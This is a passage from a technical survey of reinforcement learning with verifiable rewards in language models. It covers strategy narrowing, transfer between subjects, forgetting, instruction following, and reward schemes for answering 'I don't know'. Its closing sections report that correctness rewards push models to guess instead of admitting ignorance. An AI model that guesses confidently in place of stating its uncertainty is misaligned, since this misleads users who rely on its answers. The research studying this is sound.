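| B | 30% | 37.5% |
| C | 20% | 0% |

After training, the model is better at a related task that needs strategy B, even though nobody trained it on that task. It can no longer solve a task that needs strategy C, although the base model would almost certainly have found C within a few dozen attempts. The training reward is the same in both cases, so the outcome depends on which strategy the new task needs.

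The general rule compares the new question with the training questions. Each training question supports the strategies that solve it, with a weight that depends on how similar its internal features are to those of the new question. The strategies with the most total support survive. If S is the set of survivors and M is the set of strategies that work on the new question, the chance of choosing a working strategy after training is

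π₀(S ∩ M) / π₀(S),

where π₀ is the base model's probability. For the task that needs B, this is 30% divided by 80%.

The same rule can widen coverage without creating a strategy. Suppose that, before training, the strategies that survive it had a combined probability of 1% on a new question, and the one that works had 0.1%. Training raises the working strategy's probability to 0.1/1, or 10%, and the chance of using it at least once in 16 attempts rises from 1.6% to 81%. Coverage falls when training eliminates every strategy that works on a question. Cheng and colleagues prove that both effects are possible and that pass@k at large k depends mainly on questions with very low success rates.

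The 62.5/37.5/0 split depends on a KL penalty that is positive but shrinks towards zero. The penalty keeps the model close to its original preferences among strategies that work equally well. With no penalty, the mathematical model converges on A alone because A started with the highest probability, so it also fails the task that needs B.

The proof also relies on several other assumptions:

- The strategies come from a fixed list, and the features that represent each question don't change.
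- The training questions are distinct enough for the model to fit each one separately, and training continues until it converges.
- For the results on coverage, choosing a working strategy always leads to a correct answer.

This limit can exaggerate small differences, because real training stops long before reaching it. If A solves 60 equally similar training questions and B solves 59, then in the theory B eventually disappears. The theory also assumes a fixed list of strategies, so it can't represent the invention of a new one. It therefore proves that wider coverage doesn't require new strategies, but it doesn't show whether language models ever acquire them.

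### Two models move in opposite directions

The theory predicts that the same training can affect models differently if they start with different preferences. Cheng and colleagues tested both models on 14 tasks outside mathematics, and the two models' scores moved in opposite directions on eight.

| Task | Qwen before and after | Gemma before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Programming contests (CodeContests) | 21.0% → 23.6% | 24.4% → 21.0% |
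| Graduate-level science (GPQA-Diamond) | 42.4% → 47.3% | 38.1% → 35.9% |
| Planning (ACPBench) | 54.3% → 66.1% | 69.3% → 65.0% |
| Common sense about time (MC-TACO) | 50.0% → 63.5% | 76.5% → 68.1% |
| Calling software tools (ToolUse) | 30.9% → 22.7% | 43.3% → 52.6% |
| Questions about a passage (CoQA) | 11.8% → 53.6% | 52.3% → 78.6% |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 66.2% → 59.6% | 69.3% → 68.1% |

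Qwen improved on eight of the 14 tasks and Gemma on four. Both got worse at following instructions, at detecting false statements and on two safety tests. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of strategy preferences, because only Gemma had already had instruction training. Qwen's very low starting score on questions about a passage, for instance, may partly reflect trouble with the format. Gemma also gained much less on the math tests, so the same training data had changed it less.

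Some losses are also hard to describe as the wrong choice of strategy. In one tool-use task, the base Qwen model made a single correct request for facts about axolotls. After training, it made the same request but didn't stop there. It invented the next part of the conversation and repeated the request, so the grader marked it wrong.

Supervised fine-tuning caused wider losses in the same experiment. After the two models were trained to imitate 40,000 math solutions from a larger Qwen model, Gemma got worse on all 14 outside tasks and Qwen on ten. In the theory, supervised fine-tuning preserves only the strategies in the examples, while reinforcement learning preserves every strategy that earns the reward. But fine-tuning raised Qwen's score on the 2024 AIME problems to 63.0%, compared with 33.1% after reinforcement learning on mathematics.

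Cheng and colleagues also tested whether early progress predicts later results. They fitted curves to Qwen's scores over the first 200 training steps, then continued training to step 350. The curves predicted the later math scores well but were less reliable for coding and planning.

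## What carries over from one subject to another

Experiments provide fairly good evidence that reinforcement learning damages a model's other abilities less than supervised fine-tuning (SFT) does. They also provide evidence, in some cases, that the gains from reinforcement learning spread to similar tasks, but not that they spread to all tasks. The results depend heavily on the starting model. For example, a model that often fails to put its answers in the expected format can improve on many tests after training on almost any subject.

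### Eighteen models inside and outside their training subjects

*Breaking Barriers* (Hu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) compared 18 openly available models with the models their developers had started from. It used 16 tests: four in math, seven in coding, and five that required either knowledge of medicine, law or finance or checking facts against tables. Average accuracy rose by 2.87 percentage points on tests in subjects that a model's reinforcement learning had covered and fell by 3.19 points on tests in other subjects.

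A few models account for most of both averages. Two coding models from the Absolute Zero project gained 30 and 25 points on coding tests, and without them the average inside change is −0.2. One of the two started from Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, which scored 0.5% on the short Python exercises in MBPP, although the smaller 3B version scored 67.3%. The larger model is very unlikely to have been that much worse at programming, so it probably lost marks for the form of its answers. On outside tests, three models lost between 23 and 28 points, while the other 15 gained 1.3 points on average. The median changes, a gain of 1.7 points inside and a loss of 2.5 outside, have the same signs as the averages, but the averages are a poor guide to how any one model changed.

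Math and code appeared to help each other. Models trained only on math gained 2.2 points on math tests and 4.8 on coding tests, while models trained only on code gained 9.5 points on coding tests and 15.4 on math tests. The code-only figures again include the Absolute Zero models. The 7B model went from 11.4% to 80.1% on the grade-school problems in GSM8K, which is more than coding practice is likely to explain. Models trained on math, code or both lost 0.3 points on the knowledge tests.

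### One small model and three subjects

Released models differ in their data, algorithms and settings, so Hu and colleagues also ran a controlled experiment. They took DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small model that had already learned to imitate DeepSeek-R1, and trained three copies with GRPO. Each copy trained once on 40,000 problems from one subject, with the same settings for all three. The table shows percent accuracy on some of the tests.

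| Test | Before training | Trained on math | Trained on code | Trained on knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grade-school math (GSM8K) | 74.7 | 78.9 | 70.0 | 75.7 |
| Competition math (AIME 2024) | 27.9 | 31.9 | 29.6 | 32.3 |
| Short Python exercises (MBPP) | 47.4 | 51.4 | 54.0 | 49.3 |
| Python functions (HumanEval) | 65.2 | 68.9 | 53.0 | 59.1 |
| Medical research (PubMedQA) | 61.6 | 63.6 | 66.2 | 63.6 |
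| Medical exams (MedQA) | 26.1 | 23.3 | 22.2 | 22.1 |
| Law (LegalBench) | 58.6 | 58.5 | 59.1 | 58.4 |
| Finance (FinBench) | 52.0 | 44.7 | 47.2 | 41.4 |

Math training helped with code, but code training did not help with math overall. The evidence that each helps the other therefore comes from the 18 released models. Results also varied within a subject. Code training lowered the model's HumanEval score by 12 points but more than doubled its score on another coding test, BigCodeBench, from 11.2% to 25.3%.

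Training on math or code did not improve overall performance on the knowledge tests. Most of the decline was in finance and medical exams, while law scores barely changed and scores on medical research questions improved. Training on a broad mixture of knowledge questions also did not help with other knowledge questions. The copy of the model trained this way lost 10.6 points in finance, even though its average training reward had risen by 71%.

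Hu and colleagues suggest that transfer depends on how similar the reasoning is. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 solve 1,470 of the test problems and GPT-4o label each step of its reasoning, for example as planning, calculating or checking. They then compared subjects with the Jeffreys divergence,

Σ (pᵢ − qᵢ) ln(pᵢ / qᵢ),

where pᵢ and qᵢ are the shares of step type i in the two subjects. It is zero when the shares are identical. The result was 0.18 between math and code, 0.29 between math and knowledge, and 0.69 between code and knowledge. This ordering fits the broad pattern, but the measure is the same in both directions. It can't explain why math helped code while code did not help math.

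In a longer run on math, the gain in math grew from 1.7 points after 100 steps to 4.7 after 1,200, while the small but consistent loss in other subjects grew from 0.3 to 1.5. When Hu and colleagues repeated the math training on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, scores on tests outside math improved by 1.4 points on average. The model's score on medical exams rose from 20.1% to 53.5%. It can't have learned that much medicine from math problems, so it probably got better at working through a question and giving an answer that the checker could read. Its score on MBPP, a coding benchmark, fell from 56.1% to 39.5%.

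### The same questions for imitation and reinforcement

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, trained copies of Qwen3-14B-Base on the same 47,000 math problems, using either supervised fine-tuning (SFT) or reinforcement learning (RL). For SFT, the larger Qwen3-32B wrote solutions, and the researchers kept those with a correct final answer. One SFT copy learned from solutions written in Qwen3-32B's "thinking" mode, with long reasoning, and another from solutions written without that mode. The RL copy received only the reference answers and trained with GRPO for 140 steps, without a KL penalty.

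| Test | Base | SFT, thinking | SFT, no thinking | RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 13.0 | 52.0 | 16.0 | 55.7 |
| AIME 2025 | 9.3 | 37.0 | 13.0 | 38.0 |
| MATH500 | 60.4 | 85.0 | 77.2 | 87.8 |
| OlympiadBench | 27.9 | 25.0 | 22.7 | 33.8 |
| **Math average** | 27.7 | 49.8 | 32.2 | 53.8 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 42.6 | 55.9 | 48.7 | 57.7 |
| Coding (LiveCodeBench) | 29.7 | 21.9 | 23.5 | 40.6 |
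| Planning (ACPBench) | 10.7 | 68.6 | 69.3 | 65.4 |
| Healthcare exams (HeadQA) | 37.6 | 34.8 | 35.0 | 40.2 |
| **Other reasoning average** | 30.2 | 45.3 | 44.1 | 51.0 |
| Questions about a passage (CoQA) | 10.0 | 1.7 | 5.3 | 28.2 |
| Common sense about time (MC-TACO) | 67.7 | 38.2 | 66.1 | 74.0 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 69.2 | 42.3 | 41.4 | 70.0 |
| Detecting false statements (HaluEval) | 35.7 | 2.3 | 3.3 | 40.7 |
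| **Non-reasoning average** | 45.7 | 21.1 | 29.0 | 53.2 |

The averages for other reasoning are calculated from the individual scores because the paper's first version gave two incorrect averages. It printed 60.0 for reinforcement learning, whose four scores average 51.0, and 45.2 for SFT without thinking, whose scores average 44.1. Using the corrected averages, reinforcement learning leads the better SFT model by 5.7 points on these tests.

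The model trained by reinforcement learning improved on all 12 tests. Both SFT models improved on science and planning, got worse at coding, and scored much lower on tests that need little reasoning. Some of that drop may again be due to the format of the answers. Guessing whether a statement is false should be right about half the time, so a score of 2.3% suggests that the checker could not use most of the answers. A model that stops giving usable answers is less useful, but it may not have forgotten the facts.

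Huan and colleagues also surveyed models that other developers had released. On average across the non-reasoning tests, all nine SFT models in their main comparison got worse, while four of the five RL models improved. But seven of the nine SFT models had started from instruction-tuned models, which had more conversational ability to lose, and all five RL models had started from pretrained ones. The General-Reasoner pair avoids this mismatch because both versions started from Qwen3-14B-Base. On the non-reasoning tests, the RL version improved and the SFT version got worse.

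### The Transferability Index

To compare models, Huan and colleagues calculated how much of a model's improvement in math appeared elsewhere. For each test, they divided the change in score by the base model's score. They averaged these relative gains within each group of tests, then computed

Transferability Index = 100 × (average relative gain on other tasks) / (average relative gain on math).

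If math scores rise by 50% and other scores by 10%, the index is 20. A positive index usually means that other tasks improved, but it is also positive if scores fall on both math and the other tasks.

Because the index divides by the math gain, a model can score high simply by improving little in math. If the other tasks improve by 10%, the index is 100 when math also improves by 10%, but 200 when math improves by only 5%. This happened to the SFT model trained without thinking. Its math scores rose by an average of 18%, while its planning score rose more than sixfold, from 10.7% to 69.3%. Its index for other reasoning was 741.5, compared with the 79.6 reported for reinforcement learning.

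That one planning test dominates all three models' results. When it is included, the index for other reasoning, calculated from the table, is about 84 for reinforcement learning and 86 for SFT with thinking, so the two look equally good. Without the planning test, the index is 15 for reinforcement learning, about zero for SFT with thinking and −25 for SFT without thinking. Reinforcement learning then has a clear advantage, but much less of its math gain carries over than the printed index suggests.

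The base model's 10.7% is also a doubtful measure of its planning ability. Cheng, Huang and colleagues, who used the same base model in their experiments on strategy choice, measured 54.3% on ACPBench before math training and 66.1% after. The two teams may have used different questions or prompts. But their scores after training were nearly the same, so most of the 55-point gain in the earlier study probably came from a low starting score.

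### Staying close to the base model

Huan and colleagues attribute the difference between reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning (SFT) to on-policy training. Reinforcement learning changes the probabilities of answers that the model already produces, while SFT trains the model to reproduce text from another source, even if the model was very unlikely to write it.

The model in the earlier example uses strategies A, B and C with probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, and only A and B work. If training removes C and keeps the ratio of A to B, the KL divergence from the original model is ln(1/0.8), or 0.22, the smallest possible for a model that always chooses a working strategy. If the model instead imitates a teacher that always uses B, the divergence is ln(1/0.3), or 1.20. If reinforcement learning settles on A alone, it is ln(1/0.5), or 0.69. All three trained models always choose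 a working strategy, but the one trained by imitation is furthest from the original.

Measurements on the Qwen models fit this account. On MATH500, the distance from the base model was 0.084 after reinforcement learning and 0.372 after SFT without thinking. On IFEval, the distances were 0.019 and 0.283. The researchers also asked the models for a resignation email. In the RL model's reply, 14 tokens had a different rank among the base model's likely next tokens, compared with 158 in the reply of the SFT model trained on thinking-mode solutions. Many of the 158 were words like "Wait" and "Hmm", which came from its math training solutions.

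Part of the gap may come from the learning rate, which scales the size of each update and was 50 times higher for SFT. Another measurement is also hard to fit into the account. On non-reasoning tasks, the models' average internal states shifted by almost the same amount after reinforcement learning (36.9) as after SFT with thinking (38.2), yet the reinforcement learning model's scores rose and the SFT model's fell.

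*RL's Razor* (2025) turns the idea into a general rule: the further a model moves from its base model on the new task, measured by KL divergence, the more it forgets of its old tasks. The rule held for both reinforcement learning and SFT. When the researchers used SFT to copy the output of an RL-trained model, the copy had roughly the same trade-off between new-task accuracy and forgetting. The trade-off depended on the model's final distribution of answers, not on the algorithm that produced it. Lambert reports an R² of 0.96, meaning that KL divergence accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting. He finds this surprising because the divergence is measured only on questions from the new task.

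*Retaining by Doing* (2025) found a much weaker relationship between distance and forgetting. The correlation across its models, methods and datasets was 0.52, so distance accounted for only about 27% of the variation. The paper notes that the evidence in *RL's Razor* came mostly from synthetic tasks. However, it measured each of its own distances on only 100 examples and pooled different models and datasets, both of which could weaken the correlation. GRPO still moved the models less than SFT and caused less forgetting, and SFT on answers generated during reinforcement learning also reduced forgetting. In both papers, the source of the training answers matters, but their findings differ on whether distance explains why.

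The 2026 ICML version of *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* adds experiments that test the source of the training answers separately from the training signal. It identifies on-policy training, in which the model learns from answers it generated itself, as the main cause of better transfer, whether the signal comes from reinforcement learning or supervised fine-tuning (SFT). The claim that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting than SFT is therefore too broad, because most of these SFT models were trained on another model's answers, and SFT on text more familiar to the model can do less damage.

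Reinforcement learning can restore an ability that imitation has suppressed. In *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers*, Zouak, Boukhalfa and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on 1,000 counterexamples to false mathematical statements. The share of true theorems that the model recognised as true fell from 27% to zero, apparently because it had learned to produce something that looked like a counterexample to any statement. Reinforcement learning with a simple reward for a valid counterexample then raised the share to 65%, although this stage also contained only false statements. A reward with partial credit raised it only to 34%. In both runs, the KL penalty kept the model close to the fine-tuned model, so the recovery can't have come from a pull back towards the original model.

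### Six subjects in GURU

The experiments so far mostly train on math. In *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025) built GURU, a dataset covering six subjects: math, code, science, logic puzzles, questions about tables, and "simulation", in which the model predicts a program's output or infers its input without running it. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on 3,000 examples from one subject at a time. The table gives the gain over the base model in percentage points, averaged over the tests in each subject.

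| Trained on | Math | Code | Science | Logic | Simulation | Tables |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math | 17.0 | 2.6 | 5.2 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 2.7 |
| Code | 5.9 | 9.3 | 7.2 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 3.7 |
| Science | 16.5 | 1.3 | 3.7 | 2.7 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Logic | 5.8 | 6.8 | 5.2 | 25.4 | 0.0 | 4.2 |
| Simulation | 13.4 | 5.8 | 7.7 | 4.4 | 8.0 | 8.7 |
| Tables | 11.5 | 4.6 | 6.2 | 2.8 | 2.5 | 23.2 |

None of the averages fell. Math improved almost as much after training on science (16.5 points) as after training on math (17.0). On zebra puzzles, however, which are logic puzzles where the solver works out who owns what from a list of clues, the base model scored 4.1%. Training on logic raised this to 42.2%, but no other single subject raised it above 4.7%.

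Cheng, Hao and colleagues suggest that Qwen's pre-training data contained so much math, code and science that training on almost any reasoning task brings out the model's abilities in those subjects. They think logic, simulation and tables were rarer, so the model needs direct training on them. This is a hypothesis, because they did not measure how often each subject appeared in the pre-training data.

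The model may instead have been learning to follow the format. The researchers tried to limit this by training until the scores levelled off and repeating the experiment on a 32-billion-parameter model, which is better at following instructions without extra training. The pattern was very similar. However, they chose the version of each model with the best average across the same tests, which favours positive results. Each test also had at most 200 questions, so a gain of one or two points could easily be due to chance.

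The difficulty of the training problems also matters. In a separate comparison, a model trained on harder math problems scored 21.7% on AIME, against 15.8% for one trained on an unfiltered set. On the easier coding test HumanEval, it scored lower, at 73.1% against 82.3%. Developers who keep only the hardest problems may therefore lose some of the transfer to other subjects.

### Twelve pairs of subjects

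Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026) set out to prove that a model's gains extend to questions it hasn't seen, in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*. A generalisation bound guarantees, with a stated probability, that a model's true accuracy is at least a certain value. These bounds are often too weak to be useful for large models, which have enough parameters to memorise their training data.

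Zhu and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-4B on one subject with reinforcement learning, then transferred what it had learned to a student model with only 3,984 adjustable numbers, each limited to five possible values. The math student's update fits in 7,726 bits, less than a kilobyte. That is far too little to store answers to the 456,285 training problems, so a high score must mostly reflect something that works on new problems of the same kind. Across math, code, general knowledge and SQL database queries, the accuracy guaranteed on such new problems exceeded the base model's measured accuracy by 9 to 51 points.

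They also tested each student on the other three subjects. For these tests the bound is

true accuracy ≥ measured accuracy − (1 + 1/√n) √(ln(2/δ) / 2m),

where m is the number of questions, n is the number of answers to each one, and δ is the chance that the guarantee fails. With 4,096 questions, 64 answers each and δ = 0.05, the deduction is about 2.4 points. This is a margin of error on a test the student has actually taken, and it requires questions with known answers from the new subject. It does not predict transfer to subjects that nobody has tested.

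In nine of the twelve pairs, the guaranteed accuracy was higher than the base model's measured accuracy. Training on math carried over best, with improvements on all three other subjects and a guaranteed gain of 25.9 points on general knowledge. The worst result was for the student trained on SQL, which came out 4.0 points below the base model on math. In one of the other two failures, the guaranteed accuracy was only 0.3 points below the base model's accuracy, so that student's measured accuracy was probably a little higher than the base model's.

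The gain on general knowledge seems to contradict *Breaking Barriers*, and Yuxuan Zhu and Daniel Kang worked on both papers. Answer format may partly explain the gain. The math and general-knowledge tests both required a boxed answer within 4,096 tokens, so a student that had learned to box its answer in time would do better on both. SQL tasks needed different tags and allowed several rounds of queries, and no student trained on another subject had a guaranteed accuracy above 13% on them. But format can't explain the whole gain, because training on general knowledge should then have helped math about as much, and it did not.

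### Why the studies disagree

The studies differ most clearly in their starting models. Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-14B-Base were pretrained models with low scores on several tests. In the GURU experiments and those of Huan and colleagues, reinforcement learning on one subject raised nearly all of these models' group averages and lowered none. The 1.5B model in *Breaking Barriers* had already learned, by imitating DeepSeek-R1, to write out reasoning and finish with an answer. It had less to gain from further practice, and its scores outside the training subject mostly changed little or fell. This explanation fits the unusually large gains in planning and medicine, but the models also differ in size, family and training data.

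The effect of model size is harder to assess. The GURU results were similar for the 7B and 32B models. Hu and colleagues found no clear improvement in transfer with size among related models, but they had only a few families to compare. Their paper also gives two different figures, 23.3 and 38.8 points, for the drop in one model's score outside the subject it was trained on. None of these experiments trained a 1.5B and a 14B model from the same family with the same recipe.

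The studies also differ in which other subjects they test. Finance accounts for much of the loss in *Breaking Barriers*, but neither Huan and colleagues nor the single-subject GURU experiments included a dedicated finance test. All of them test coding, and those results agree more closely. Math training raised LiveCodeBench scores from 17.5% to 20.3% for the 1.5B model, from 29.7% to 40.6% for Qwen3-14B and from 10.8% to 11.8% for Qwen2.5-7B, and Zhu and colleagues also found a gain. These coding results are the best evidence that improvements spread to related tasks. One exception is Gemma, which got worse at programming contests after the math training described by Cheng, Huang and colleagues.

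Similarity between tasks is also hard to judge in advance. In the GURU experiments, training on writing code improved the model's predictions of program outputs by only 1.5 points, though the two tasks seem closely related. Training on output prediction raised math scores by 13.4 points. Developers have to test a model on the new task to know whether a gain will carry over.

Gains did not spread to every kind of task in these experiments. The 1.5B model got worse at finance questions whichever subject it was trained on, and training on most subjects in GURU did not improve performance on zebra puzzles. Instruction following improved slightly in the experiment by Huan and colleagues but got worse in the one by Cheng, Huang and colleagues, although both used the same base model. All these tests have answers that a program can check, so they provide little evidence about open-ended conversation.

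## What a correctness score leaves out

A program that checks whether the answer is 77 gives the same reward to a clear solution and a muddled one, and nothing extra for keeping to a word limit. Training may therefore improve clarity, damage it or leave it unchanged, depending on what else the model learns. But training discourages the model from admitting that it doesn't know, because a guess sometimes earns a reward and "I don't know" never does.

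### Equal in math, far apart in conversation

Most comparisons of RLVR with RLHF change the prompts and the reward together. Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Where and What to Reward*, varied them separately. They trained copies of Qwen3-4B-Base on 5,000 prompts each, with the same algorithm and number of training steps. Each copy was trained on competition math, web questions from many subjects (mostly scientific), or open-ended chat requests, such as one for affordable places to stay in Hong Kong. Only 4.4% of the chat prompts were about math or statistics. The reward came either from a verifier with access to the reference answer or from a reward model without it.

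Yin and colleagues measured conversational ability with two tests in which a language model compares each reply with one from an older OpenAI model. AlpacaEval 2 reports a win rate adjusted for reply length, and Arena-Hard uses harder requests. All figures in the table are percentages.

| Training prompts and reward | MATH500 | Python functions (HumanEval) | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
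| None (base model) | 71.6 | 58.5 | 4.3 | 26.5 |
| Math, verifier | 79.8 | 82.9 | 29.9 | 64.2 |
| Web questions, verifier | 77.6 | 84.2 | 35.1 | 65.9 |
| Math, reward model | 78.8 | 81.1 | 34.3 | 65.8 |
| Web questions, reward model | 78.6 | 78.0 | 47.8 | 73.7 |
| Half math and half chat, reward model | 78.6 | 81.1 | 54.0 | 76.6 |
| Chat, reward model | 79.2 | 82.3 | 61.2 | 79.4 |

Two copies of a model, one trained on math with a verifier and the other on chat with a reward model, scored almost equally on MATH500, but the second won about twice as often on AlpacaEval. Changing only the prompts or only the type of reward had a smaller effect. Replacing the verifier with a reward model added 4.4 points on AlpacaEval when the prompts were math and 12.7 when they were web questions. Replies to a math problem can't differ much in helpfulness, so using a reward model makes less difference on math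 prompts.

Correctness rewards did help conversation, since the base model's win rate was only 4.3%. This is probably in part because the model learned to finish its replies. The base model hit the 4,096-token limit on 25.6% of Arena-Hard requests, compared with 3.2% for the copy trained on math with a verifier. Yin and colleagues also trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which had already learned to hold a conversation. Training on math with a verifier raised its AlpacaEval score only from 20.8% to 23.3%, while training on chat with a reward model raised it to 35.1%.

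The gain from math also levelled off. The Qwen copy trained with the verifier scored 27.2% on AlpacaEval after five passes through its prompts, 29.7% after ten and 29.9% after fifteen. The copy trained on chat went from 42.4% to 45.1% and then to 61.2%. More questions with checkable answers don't seem to prevent the levelling off. General-Reasoner-4B, which another team trained with the same kind of verifier on 230,000 web questions, scored 30.3%.

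A plateau suggests that the verifier's score doesn't depend on what makes a reply good, but not that it favours bad replies. When Yin and colleagues trained the chat-trained copy again on math with a verifier, its AlpacaEval score fell from 61.2% to 52.2%, but its Arena-Hard score rose slightly, from 79.4% to 80.2%. A second round on web questions with a verifier hardly changed either score. Correctness training may therefore damage conversational skill somewhat, but by much less than the original gap.

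### How far to trust the conversation scores

No people rated these conversations. The main judge was Qwen2-72B-Instruct, and a second judge, Gemini 3.8 Flash, gave all the models much lower scores. It gave the math copy 8.9% on AlpacaEval and the chat copy 21.9%, which kept the order the same but shrank the gap from 31 points to 13. A reward model and an AI judge may also both give high scores for features of a reply that users don't value. The ranking is therefore more reliable than the size of the difference.

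Reply length alone doesn't seem to explain the differences in score. Judges often prefer longer replies, and the chat copy's median AlpacaEval reply was 729 tokens long, compared with about 440 for the copies trained with a verifier. But AlpacaEval's win rate already adjusts for length, and the chat copy still led the math copy by 77.0% to 62.8% on Arena-Hard after Yin and colleagues adjusted those scores for length and formatting. The math copy trained with a reward model also scored higher than the one trained with a verifier, even though its AlpacaEval replies were shorter.

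The models were small, and most training runs were not repeated. An 8-billion-parameter Qwen model gave a similar result. It scored 82.4% on MATH500 and 35.6% on AlpacaEval after training on math with a verifier, and 81.0% and 63.6% after training on chat with a reward model. During training, every answer had to fit in 3,072 tokens, so the experiment doesn't cover models that reason at length before replying.

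### Requests about format and length

People often say how they want a question answered as well as what they want to know. *Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control* (Fu, Gu and colleagues, 2025) introduces MathIF, a test of 420 math problems that each come with one to three requests about the response. The requests, such as to use fewer than 500 words, avoid commas or end with a particular phrase, are all ones a program can check. The best of the 23 reasoning models tested met all the requests on only 50.7% of the problems.

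That figure doesn't show whether reasoning training was the cause, so Fu and colleagues trained four Qwen2.5 models themselves. They trained one copy of each with reinforcement learning on about 40,000 math problems, rewarding correct answers. They trained another to imitate 18,000 correct solutions from a larger reasoning model. The table gives the percentage of MathIF problems on which each model met every request.

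| Starting model | Before training | After reinforcement learning | After imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 10.0 | 9.5 | 7.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 16.0 | 10.5 | 7.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 9.3 | 8.3 | 7.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 9.8 | 7.9 | 8.1 |

All the scores fell, but only one of the drops after reinforcement learning was large. Qwen2.5-7B followed instructions on 67 problems before training and 44 after. The other three models dropped by two, four and eight problems, but they had followed instructions on few problems to begin with. Over the same training, Qwen2.5-7B's average math accuracy rose from 13.6% to 28.4%.

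The reward depended only on the final answer, so it gave the model no direct reason to ignore a request. Training seems to have affected obedience indirectly, through the length of the answers. Fu and colleagues took a 1.5-billion-parameter model that already wrote long workings and trained copies of it with different limits on answer length. Answers over the limit earned nothing. With a limit of about 1,000 tokens, the share of problems on which the model met every request rose from 17.1% to 19.1%, but its math accuracy fell from 36.1% to 28.7%. With a limit of about 8,000 tokens, that share fell to 14.3% and accuracy rose to 39.8%.

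Fu and colleagues suspect that a model loses track of a request after thousands of tokens of reasoning. When they repeated the request at the end of the reasoning, Qwen3-32B met every request on 59.3% of the problems, up from 43.8%, but its math accuracy dropped from 70.0% to 63.8%. The model could evidently follow many of the requests it had been missing. However, a reminder makes a request more prominent at any distance, so the improvement might not be due to the shorter distance.

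Newer results are more mixed. Wei, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Verifier-Induced Support Reshaping in On-Policy Optimization*, trained Qwen3-8B-Base on 7,500 math problems and then sampled 32 replies to each prompt in the instruction-following test IFEval. The average success rate rose by 6.5 percentage points, but the share of prompts with at least one successful reply fell by 9.8 points. On prompts it had sometimes got right, the model moved towards always or never succeeding, the same narrowing that other researchers found on math problems. A second model and a second test showed the same pattern, though the researchers ran each training setup only once.

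This may partly explain why math training raised IFEval scores in one earlier study and lowered them in another. The model trained by Wei and colleagues would be slightly more likely to follow instructions for a user who asks once, but a developer who wants to train it further on instructions would find fewer successes to reward.

Wei and colleagues also counted replies that were both correct and obedient. On MathIF, math training raised the share of correct replies from 35.9% to 47.2%, while the share that met every request stayed at about 25%. The share that did both rose from 9.4% to 11.8%, close to the 11.9% (47.2% of 25.3%) expected if correctness and obedience were independent. In this experiment, at least, the correctness reward seems to have neither encouraged nor discouraged obedience.

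A reward for following instructions can also fail to measure mathematical ability. When Wei and colleagues trained the models only on checkable instructions, the models began to open their math replies with an answer instead of a derivation, and solved fewer AIME problems within 32 attempts. Forcing the first few words of each reply to introduce a step-by-step solution recovered some of the loss, so the training had changed how the models answered more than it had removed their mathematical ability.

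Users can also give instructions about the reasoning itself, such as which language to use. *ReasonIF* (2025) found that the reasoning of open models, including DeepSeek-R1, followed such instructions less than 25% of the time. The paper tested only finished models, so its results can't separate the effect of correctness rewards from that of the rest of their training.

### Why guessing pays

Suppose a correct answer gets a reward of 1, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both get 0. The average reward for a guess is then its probability of being right, so guessing is always at least as good on average as admitting ignorance. For example, a guess with a 10% chance of being right gets an average reward of 0.1.

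If one of eight sampled answers is correct, five are wrong and two are "I don't know", GRPO gives the correct one an advantage of +2.65 and each of the other seven −0.38. The two honest replies are therefore penalised as much as the five wrong ones.

Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, measured how reinforcement finetuning changes models' responses to questions that have no answer. They had OpenAI's o3-mini alter competition problems, for example by deleting a number needed for the solution, and told the models to reply "I don't know" when they didn't know. After ordinary training on answerable math problems, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct declined 8% of the unanswerable word problems in one human-labelled test, down from 30% before training. Of the three other models they trained, two declined 1% or fewer of the questions in every test, and the third declined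 1% or fewer in both math tests.

Shi and colleagues then replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable ones and gave a reward of 1 for declining those. After this training, Qwen2.5-7B declined 81% of the unanswerable word problems and 94% of a set of unanswerable factual questions, up from 1% in both cases, so the effect of training on mathematics extended to factual questions. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, however, still declined only 4% of the unanswerable word problems and needed a larger share of unanswerable examples.

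The gains came with lower scores in mathematics. The instruction-tuned Qwen model's score on GSM8K fell from 90% to 85%, and three of the four models lost 7 to 10 points on a set of 40 competition problems. Every question in the factual test was unanswerable, so a model that declined all factual questions would score 100%. Because the answerable tests were all in mathematics, Shi and colleagues can't rule out that their models had become too reluctant to answer factual questions.

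Their reward also gave the model no reason to admit ordinary doubt. On an answerable problem, "I don't know" earned the same 0 as a wrong answer, so a model with even a 10% chance of being right would score better on average by guessing. The trained model had learned to spot questions with missing information, which is useful but a different skill from knowing when its own answer is uncertain.

### What a penalty for errors does

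To make doubt count, a developer can subtract a penalty c for each wrong answer and leave "I don't know" at 0. Answering then earns

p − c(1 − p)

on average, which is above zero only if p > c / (1 + c). With c = 1 the threshold is 50%, as *TIAR* (2026) points out for a common reward of 1, 0 and −1. With c = 3 it is 75%. A model that is 60% sure would expect to earn 0.6 − 3 × 0.4 = −0.6 by answering, so it should decline.

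This calculation gives the best policy for each question, but training may not find it. In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) tested rewards for "I don't know" on grade-school math with Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, which was right on 70.1% of the training problems it answered. Let b be the reward for "I don't know" and r the reward for a correct answer, both relative to the reward for a wrong answer. Their rule predicts that the model will keep answering if pr/b is above 1, where p is its average accuracy before training. A penalty of c for a wrong answer gives b = c and r = 1 + c, so the threshold is the same as before but applies to average accuracy instead of to each question.

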